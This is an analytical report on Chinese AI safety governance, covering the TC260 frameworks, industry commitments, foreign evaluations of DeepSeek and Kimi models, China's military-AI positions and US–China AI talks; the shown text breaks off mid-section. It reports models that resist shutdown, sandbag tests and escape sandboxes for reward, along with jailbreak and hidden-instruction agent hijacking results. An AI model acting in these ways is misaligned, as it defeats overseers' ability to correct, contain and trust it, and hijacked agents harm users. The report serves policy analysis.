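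TC260 has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment stresses that the framework isn't binding but thinks it may preview future standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence without rushing into new binding law.

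The three versions treat loss of control with increasing urgency:

- In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power.
- In version 2.0, it added a sudden leap in intelligence beyond what people expect, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains.
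- In version 3.0, it discussed behaviour that developers had already reported, including models that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities from testers.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the best evidence that Chinese regulators follow the same research as their Western counterparts. It describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that performed worse on purpose after recognising a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. The last case closely resembles the OpenAI incident in July. The committee also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its speed and direction might exceed human control.

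In the same document, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" and safety the starting point and goal of governance. It also lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk to AI, in the same chapter as hallucinations and deceptive models. This fits the broad meaning of *anquan*, since a laboratory that loses its supply of chips has a security problem. But a Western official who wanted to discuss the framework would also find a complaint about American policy in it.

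According to Zhao, the guidance asks developers to validate safety during training. It gives outside evaluators no legal right to enter a laboratory and check, though Chinese standards allow developers to hire third-party assessors, and TC260 envisages outside researchers testing open models. A developer could use the framework to build a good safety programme, but could also ignore it as long as its chatbot passed registration.

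### What companies have promised and published

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The alliance is linked to CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. The signatories promised to create safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks and be more open about their models' abilities and limits. The Carnegie Endowment noted that these promises were similar to those of Western developers, and called this a surprising consensus between companies whose governments had made little progress together.

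It is harder to find out whether the companies kept their commitments. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that CAICT restated the commitments at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek was among the companies missing from this second round, which the paper treated as a bad sign.

A reader commenting below the article disputes this, writing that the so-called second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The reader adds that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. If the commenter is right, DeepSeek's absence means very little, though the disclosures would still be companies' accounts of their own work.

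The alliance has since turned to agents. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, thirteen Chinese companies have signed separate commitments on agent safety, and the alliance has tested cloud services that host OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that prompted official security warnings in early 2026. CAICT also invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Because registration is voluntary, the companies with the weakest safety practices may not take part.

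#### Zhipu after Seoul

Zhipu made a more specific promise than the domestic signatories. Under the Seoul commitments, it agreed to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit. Eight months after that deadline, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Zhipu is the clearest case of a missed deadline, because MiniMax and 01.AI joined only at the time of the Paris summit.

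Several Western and other foreign signatories also fell short, so the failure isn't unique to Chinese companies. But it shows that Zhipu's signature is weak evidence of what the company does in practice.

Chinese companies have shown signs of more caution since then. In autumn 2026, Wagner and Lindblad reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, limits on cyber-offence in Moonshot's Kimi models and a new safety department at ByteDance. A staged release delays a company and may lose it customers, so it is stronger evidence of caution than a signature. Outsiders would still need a published threshold to judge whether Zhipu would ever withhold a model permanently.

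According to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on technological competition. She thinks Chinese developers worry more about breaking political content rules, which could soon hurt their business, than about a capability threshold they might reach later.

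Another explanation, which Asia Society heard from several people at the 2026 Shanghai conference, is that US chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. This is plausible for evaluations that need a lot of computing power, but writing a risk policy needs very little.

#### The Shanghai framework

The most complete frontier risk policy published in China is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The framework sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed or deployed further.

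None of the tested models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or strategic deception. No model crossed it for cyber-offence or uncontrolled AI research. In biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

Elmgren and colleagues consider this work a significant step for China, where testers had paid little attention to whether models could deceive strategically or help with biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. But they also find Chinese evaluation far less mature than American and British work. The results are also well over a year old, and the thresholds do not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

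State testers have also looked at misuse. In November 2025, CAICT published an AI safety report and an evaluation of coding models, and found that most of the models had weak safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT nonetheless gave loss of control only a medium-to-low priority, while TC260 would treat it as a more serious risk the following September.

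### What foreign testers found

Foreign testers can examine Chinese open-weight models without permission, which partly makes up for the lack of company reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, published the most detailed government evaluation in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with American models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.

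In one test, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%.

CAISI also tested whether an attacker could take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it was working on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

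CAISI is not a neutral tester, since its parent department also runs the export controls on China. The models are more than a year old, and a model's compliance with a request doesn't show that its answer would have helped a criminal. Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for a slightly different choice of questions to explain. It suggests that DeepSeek had done much less than its American rivals to prevent misuse. DeepSeek released R1-0528 about five months after joining the AIIA commitments.

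Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August 2026 and found that it could bypass the institute's sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The test shows that a Chinese model can evade containment, as American models already had. Reuters gives no success rate or details of the set-up, so its report doesn't establish whether Kimi K3 does so more often than those models.

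### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed. Two days after the essay appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

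Besides asking for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China, as AP reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese state media focused on his comments about China. CNA quoted a China Daily editorial that likened the American companies' plan to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

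David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, concluded that China had "already rejected" slowing down, according to AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Zhao interprets Guo's answer more narrowly, as a response to how Amodei framed China, not a position on any particular method of pacing. Guo's wording supports this interpretation, because he never said whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries. But he didn't offer such a limit either, and no Chinese official is known to have proposed a pause.

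Guo's tone was different the next day, when a reporter asked how China assessed AI's risks. He said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and cited TC260's new framework as evidence that China was acting (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). Beijing evidently wants credit for managing the risks without accepting slower development. Trump also opposed a slowdown, so China's position on this point was close to Washington's.

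### Three explanations of what Beijing wants

#### Chinese leaders are seriously worried about catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, makes the most hopeful case. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could turn AI into a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. In July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

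These statements have been consistent over several years, and some come from the top of the political system. Framework 3.0 strengthens the case because it is written mainly for Chinese companies and describes the dangers in technical detail. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, also warned at home on 1 September 2026 about frontier models escaping sandboxes and attacking real systems.

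The strongest objection to relying on speeches is that delegates can give them without changing anything at home. MIRI gathered statements but did not check them against Chinese rules or company practice. The most alarming quotations come from scientists such as Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who can't order a laboratory to stop. If China's leaders thought catastrophe was close, they would probably have introduced a binding test for catastrophic risk by now, since they imposed one for political content within a year of ChatGPT's release.

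That reply is fair but a little too strong. The United States also had no binding federal test for frontier models, but few people would take that to mean nobody in Washington was worried.

#### Safety talk mainly serves diplomacy

Some evidence suggests that Beijing values AI safety for the diplomatic openings it provides. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China, unhappy about export controls, initially gave American proposals for safety talks "the cold shoulder". Beijing agreed to talk after recognising that the world expected leadership from both countries and that the topic had little downside.

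The Carnegie Endowment thinks the government backed CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, mainly because it wanted to take part internationally. The domestic framework also has a diplomatic side. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the framework series as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, and TC260 names WAICO as a platform for cooperation on safety.

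Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, offers a more strategic version of this view, focused on how China might catch up. She argues that Beijing's tighter rules at home and willingness to slow model releases make sense as part of a decade-long contest over whose AI the developing world uses and who writes the rules.

Beijing's talks about restricting foreign access to its best models also fit that account. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported in the summer that the Ministry of Commerce was leading the talks, and that the options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China. The Cyberspace Administration would have been a more natural lead if the main aim had been to prevent misuse, though trade officials would have to run any export licence either way.

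However, diplomacy doesn't explain why officials would spend time on technical rules that few foreign governments notice. A mandatory agent standard would impose costs on Chinese companies and bring little prestige. A diplomatic motive also doesn't rule out a sincere one. Gewirtz described why Beijing agreed to put safety on the agenda with Washington, not whether Chinese regulators fear losing control of a model.

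#### The concern is real, but growth and political control come first

Lee argues that the main tension in Chinese policy is between keeping the Party in control of information, data and social order and spreading AI quickly through the economy. People who worry about frontier risk have a role in policymaking but much less power than the security and industrial agencies.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks on 13 September 2026. He listed six kinds, starting with political security, which included fake videos of senior leaders that might cause unrest. He recommended stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and better risk monitoring, but did not suggest slowing development. Chen does take dangerous capabilities seriously, at least in a rival's models. Reuters reports that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber,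 as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure.

Asia Society similarly says that Chinese regulators still focus more on information security and content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Elmgren and colleagues say China treats frontier safety as secondary to development and economic growth, both at home and abroad.

This explanation fits the rules best. It accounts for why a test of political content is compulsory while guidance on deceptive models is voluntary, and why TC260 puts development first in a document full of warnings. It also allows for sincere scientists and useful diplomacy. That flexibility is both a strength and a weakness, because almost any mixture of Chinese actions would fit the explanation.

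Critics could object that this account fits the China of 2025 better than the China of late 2026. In about a year, TC260 moved from discussing a hypothetical leap in intelligence to describing specific cases of models deceiving their testers, and regulators began drafting a compulsory standard for agents. The Standard quotes Tse as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and rank them. China's system of political control could also let it change priorities quickly. The Cyberspace Administration already keeps a register of public models and can inspect training data, and companies are used to passing its tests. It could start testing whether models help with cyberattacks sooner than Washington could build a testing process from scratch.

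The text of the agent standard should help to settle the disagreement. A requirement only to keep logs and ask users for permission would fit the view that frontier risk is a secondary concern. Mandatory tests for deception and escape, with a ban on releasing models that fail, would be the best evidence so far that China's regulators share the concerns its delegates express.

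## What has China accepted on military AI?

China has accepted the principle that people should control military AI, but it has accepted very few limits on what its armed forces may build or use. Its firmest commitment came in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Bessent described a broader promise covering major military operations, but China's official account of the meeting contains nothing about the military.

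Military AI includes software that sorts satellite images or advises a commander, but diplomats have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. Once a person switches on such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. It relies on sensors and a stored description of the target, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control is not autonomous in this sense.

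### Summits and votes

Governments have discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, in the UN General Assembly, and under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
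| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Abstained | Against |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | Did not oppose | Against |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
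| General Assembly committee resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Did not oppose | Against |
| Weapons convention's two-year mandate, November 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |

China endorsed only the earliest and least demanding of the three REAIM texts, from 2023. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* treats the 2023 and 2024 documents as one and reports that China stayed out, which is true only of the 2024 Seoul blueprint.

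The Seoul blueprint included the principle of human control over nuclear weapons decisions, which Xi affirmed with Biden two months later. China therefore can't have refused the blueprint over that principle alone. It may have disliked other passages or preferred to give the assurance directly to Washington.

In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also encouraged each other to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", an exception that would have let China withhold almost anything.

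Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Either explanation could apply to China, though neither speaker was explaining Beijing's decision specifically.

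China has recently resisted new UN texts on military AI less than the United States has. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed its resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, and China was one of seven states that abstained, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Assembly asked parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and encouraged further exchanges between states.

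In a working paper submitted to the convention's members the month before, China (2025) called the convention irreplaceable and a crucial platform for work on autonomous weapons. Beijing may have abstained because it feared that talks in the Assembly would compete with the convention. That doesn't fully explain the abstention, though, because the Assembly left the drafting to the convention's members.

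The resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. The Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the recent UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI.

The UN General Assembly also voted to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not, but it's unclear whether China supported the demand, because the UN's summary doesn't name the 44 countries that abstained.

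In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to back negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five opponents: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China is not on the list, so it may have voted for the resolution, abstained or been absent.

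### Which autonomous weapons China would ban

China has supported some kind of ban on autonomous weapons for about a decade, but its position has shifted. In December 2016 it backed a legally binding protocol on their use, similar to the one on blinding lasers, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. Its April 2018 position paper did not repeat that support. A few days later, its delegates said they wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but one "limited to use only".

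That same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The two announcements are compatible, because a ban on use would still let a country develop, test and stockpile the weapons. But its rivals would have to trust it not to use them in a war.

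The most detailed definition is in a working paper that China (2022) submitted to the convention's expert group. China divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and suggested banning the latter, again following the model of the blinding-laser protocol. A weapon would need all five characteristics in the table below to count as unacceptable.

A loitering munition, for example, is a small aircraft that carries explosives and circles an area until it finds a target. An operator might send one to search a stretch of coast for armoured vehicles. It would attack the first vehicle that matched its stored description, without human approval. The operator could call it off by radio, and its software would not change during the flight.

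| Condition | What China means by it | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not: nobody approves the strike, but the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No: the operator can call it off |
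| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills whatever the conditions or targets | No: it looks for armoured vehicles |
| Evolution | The weapon learns by itself and gains abilities beyond human expectations | No: its software is fixed |

The munition falls well outside the ban, although it selects and attacks a target by itself. If the manufacturer removed the radio link, the weapon would meet the conditions on autonomy and termination but would still fall outside the ban, because it neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves. Even a version that hunted people instead of vehicles would be legal under China's proposal if it attacked only targets that matched a description and did not learn.

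The version without a radio link also shows a gap between China's two categories. According to the *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, China's "acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but are always under human control. A munition that nobody can recall is hard to describe as under human control, so it would be neither acceptable nor banned.

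Other governments noticed problems with the definition. Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which might allow autonomous weapons that injure people without killing them. China also said its list was "not limited to" the five characteristics, so negotiators could add a sixth and narrow the ban further.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. This would make the munition that targets people illegal and limit the use of the one that targets vehicles.

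The best defence of China's approach is that military powers are more likely to accept a narrow ban. The blinding-laser protocol was narrow too, since it covers lasers designed to blind people permanently but not those soldiers use to measure distance. But it banned weapons that several armies were developing, whereas it is hard to name a weapon that any army wants and that China's ban would stop. Few commanders would order a weapon that nobody could switch off, and the laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish between civilians and combatants.

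On 21 November 2026 the convention's members gave their expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed to binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The article does not name China on either side. Since any member can block a decision, China at least tolerated the mandate, but accepting it does not commit China to a treaty or to a broader definition than its own.

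### The nuclear statement of November 2024

When Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' accounts. The White House added that both wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", wording close to that of a 2021 Chinese position paper. The leaders did not sign a treaty or set up any way to check compliance.

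Both governments gave up little by making the statement. Neither is known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, and China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The matching accounts still matter because either government can quote the other's words back to it.

The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system misclassifies a satellite launch as a missile attack and displays a warning that a leader has ten minutes to respond. If the leader then orders a nuclear strike, the government has still kept its promise, because a human made the decision. The General Assembly's 2025 demand also covered nuclear command and communications systems, and the United States voted against it.

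### What Bessent said and what Beijing published

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC what they had agreed on military AI. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him putting it in three ways, using "SI", for superintelligence, where most people would say AI:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
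- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

"Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing one truck, whereas the other two wordings cover only major actions. The last wording is the weakest because it requires a person only at the launch of an operation, so an officer who sent out a thousand of the loitering munitions described above would satisfy it.

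The Chinese account is much more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to counter AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua wrote that the two sides "agreed" to prepare an action plan for their relationship, but it presented the AI remarks only as Xi's proposal.

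Xi's phrase was not new either, so it is weak evidence of a new military promise. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he had used nearly the same words at the White House in September.

There is no joint text to settle the difference. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

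The leaders may have discussed military operations privately, and Beijing may have chosen not to mention it. Alternatively, Bessent may have applied Xi's general phrase to the armed forces, which would be a natural reading. Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied the 2026 promise, so it is weaker than the one from Lima, which both governments put in writing.

### What "major" and "involved" leave open

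TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Each government could call its rival's operations major but not its own. An operation's size is a poor guide to its danger. An autonomous Chinese drone that sank one patrol boat near Taiwan could start a war, and a cyberattack on a power grid might involve no troops at all.

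"Involved" is just as vague. It covers an officer who studies the evidence for an hour before approving a strike, but also one who approves 200 targets an hour and, with 18 seconds for each, would mostly be trusting the machine.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans. He also said China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an enemy. A careful human check would reduce that advantage.

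Even a precise promise would be hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether a drone's software waits for approval before firing. Drones that look identical could have different settings, and a software update could remove the approval step after an inspector had left. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how much a person took part in a particular attack. Records of each approval would help, but a military that shared them would reveal how it chooses targets, and its rival would still have to trust that nobody had altered them.

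## What have China and the United States agreed on AI?

In September 2026, China and the United States both announced in writing that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. They have not published any joint limit on what companies in either country may build or release. Trump and Bessent described further promises in November, but there is no joint text to support them.

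The September agreement has produced few visible results. In early December it was still unclear whether officials had held the session due in November, and there was no public evidence that the channel was working.

### The talks that stopped after Geneva

Biden and Xi first agreed to government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve their safety. Beijing announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Neither government gave a date or an agenda.

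Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement.

Both governments called the Geneva talks constructive, but they emphasized different issues in their accounts. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China's main complaint was about US restrictions on its AI industry, which US officials had said beforehand were not open to negotiation.

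China and the United States did not hold a second round of AI talks. After Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, China still listed another round among the meetings to be held at a suitable time. Neither government is known to have explained why it did not take place.

The two sides probably didn't hold a second round of talks in the eight months after Geneva because neither had gained much from the first. The Americans had wanted to discuss the dangers of AI, while the Chinese had wanted to discuss chips. The change of president doesn't explain that delay, since Biden's officials were still in office and the two leaders agreed on their nuclear statement during those months. It may explain the lack of talks after January 2025, when Trump took office and soon escalated a trade war with China.

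The 2026 dialogue could fail in the same way. It also began with two leaders agreeing to talk and leaving the substance to officials.

### How AI came back through the trade talks

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026. The best-documented results of the Beijing summit are economic. The leaders chartered a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

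In its September fact sheet, the White House traced the two boards to Beijing but presented the AI dialogue as a result of the Washington summit. So the White House did not claim that anything Trump and Xi said about AI in May had created a permanent forum for it.

The first session of the new dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, as part of the trade consultations that He Lifeng and Bessent lead. China Daily reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part. None of the three is a specialist in AI safety, and the published accounts do not say whether anyone who tests AI models attended.

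Bessent called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). He had focused on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Within a week, the New York session led to something both governments were willing to announce, which the Geneva meeting never did. The timing probably helped, because Trump and Xi were due to meet four days later and their officials needed results for them to present. Announcing a channel was also easier than settling how it would work.

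A Chinese account of the talks supports this explanation. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very tight and that the governments would take up specific issues in November, according to 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The outlet, whose name is pronounced Yuyuan Tantian, is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It named three subjects on which the November session could make progress:

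- a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control;
- the scope and procedure for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report;
- a place for AI within broader US–China exchanges, with more countries having a say.

This list shows that the September agreement left much unsettled. Officials had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but had not yet agreed on what counted as one. The account isn't a government statement, though, and American officials did not publish a matching list.

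### The American and Chinese texts of September

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The White House released its fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its account the next day. The table compares the American wording quoted by The Korea Times with the Chinese wording in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

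| Point | White House | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Next date | "by November 2026" | In November |

The two accounts match closely apart from the name. Neither government mentioned a limit on AI development, access to the other's models or a penalty for failing to report an incident. Both said they had agreed to establish the channel, but neither said it already existed.

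The difference in dates could matter because "by November" would allow an exchange in October to count, whereas the Chinese wording requires one in November. Neither government said where the next exchange would take place, who would attend or whether it would publish the results.

Both governments used some of the same language to describe their relationship. The White House called it one of "strategic stability on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used the same phrase three days later, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). The two sides could evidently agree on wording when they wanted to, so their use of different names for the dialogue is more noticeable.

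#### What Washington means by "super intelligence"

Trump uses "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, whereas AI researchers usually use it for a system that far surpasses people in almost every field. He told reporters on 26 September that "artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said all US documents would use the new term, The Korea Times reported.

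The American text therefore covers the same technology as the Chinese one. But someone who knew only the research meaning might think the dialogue was about machines that don't exist yet. VOA used both meanings in one article, calling ordinary AI "SI" and also quoting Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans.

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but China has not adopted it. Reuters reported in September that China said it valued Washington's use of the term, yet the foreign ministry called the forum an AI dialogue, and Xi still referred to "AI" when speaking in Shenzhen two months later. China's laws and standards all refer to AI, so changing the name would cause practical trouble for no obvious benefit.

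The definition of an incident matters more than its name. If an American official reports an "SI incident" and a Chinese official records an "AI incident", they can be describing the same event. They would have a problem if only one of them thought that a stolen model should be reported.

#### What each government said the dialogue was not

Trump quickly set limits on what he would share. On 26 September he said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that he was "not looking to open it up". Epoch AI had measured an average lead of seven months in January, though the gap may have changed since then. Trump also ruled out "putting on brakes".

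The United States could share a warning about an incident, or a method for testing models, without opening up American technology, but Trump did not make that distinction. An American official preparing for the next session would have had to guess how much technical detail he would accept.

On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. He said China was willing to continue exchanges through it and "other channels", but that the UN should remain the main channel. This position lets Beijing talk to Washington without suggesting to the developing countries it courts at the UN that two powers will set the rules for everyone.

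### Two American messages on the same day

On 10 November, American officials gave different impressions of how far the talks had got. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times. He also repeated that they had agreed to set up the incident channel.

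Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious when reporters asked him that day about talks with China on AI guardrails. He said there had been conversations "at a technical level" and each side had heard the other's perspective, but "we don't have anything to announce on it", the Indian news agency IANS reported. He called the subject "still a work in progress".

The two men did not contradict each other, because Bessent was mainly describing what he expected, while Rubio was asked what had happened since the previous summit. The incident channel was already public, so Rubio may have meant that there was nothing new. Bessent also had more reason to be optimistic, since he leads the American side of the dialogue and was speaking to an audience interested in better relations with China.

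Still, Rubio's answer better reflects where things stood that week. He is also Trump's national security adviser, so he would probably have known about any finished agreement to exchange testing methods. Bessent's remark about testing remains an expectation, as neither government is known to have said since then that such an exchange took place.

An exchange of testing practices would be new for the two governments. In Geneva they compared their general approaches to AI risk, whereas Bessent was talking about what developers do before they release a model. But officials could do what he described by swapping published documents. He did not say that either country would test the other's models.

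### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year.

The Chinese account presents human control of AI only as Xi's proposal, and no official written statement confirms the military promise that Bessent described. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) places Xi's words directly after Bessent's, which makes the two look like versions of the same promise.

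The other claims about what the leaders agreed or wanted come from Trump's own interviews and his speech at the summit:

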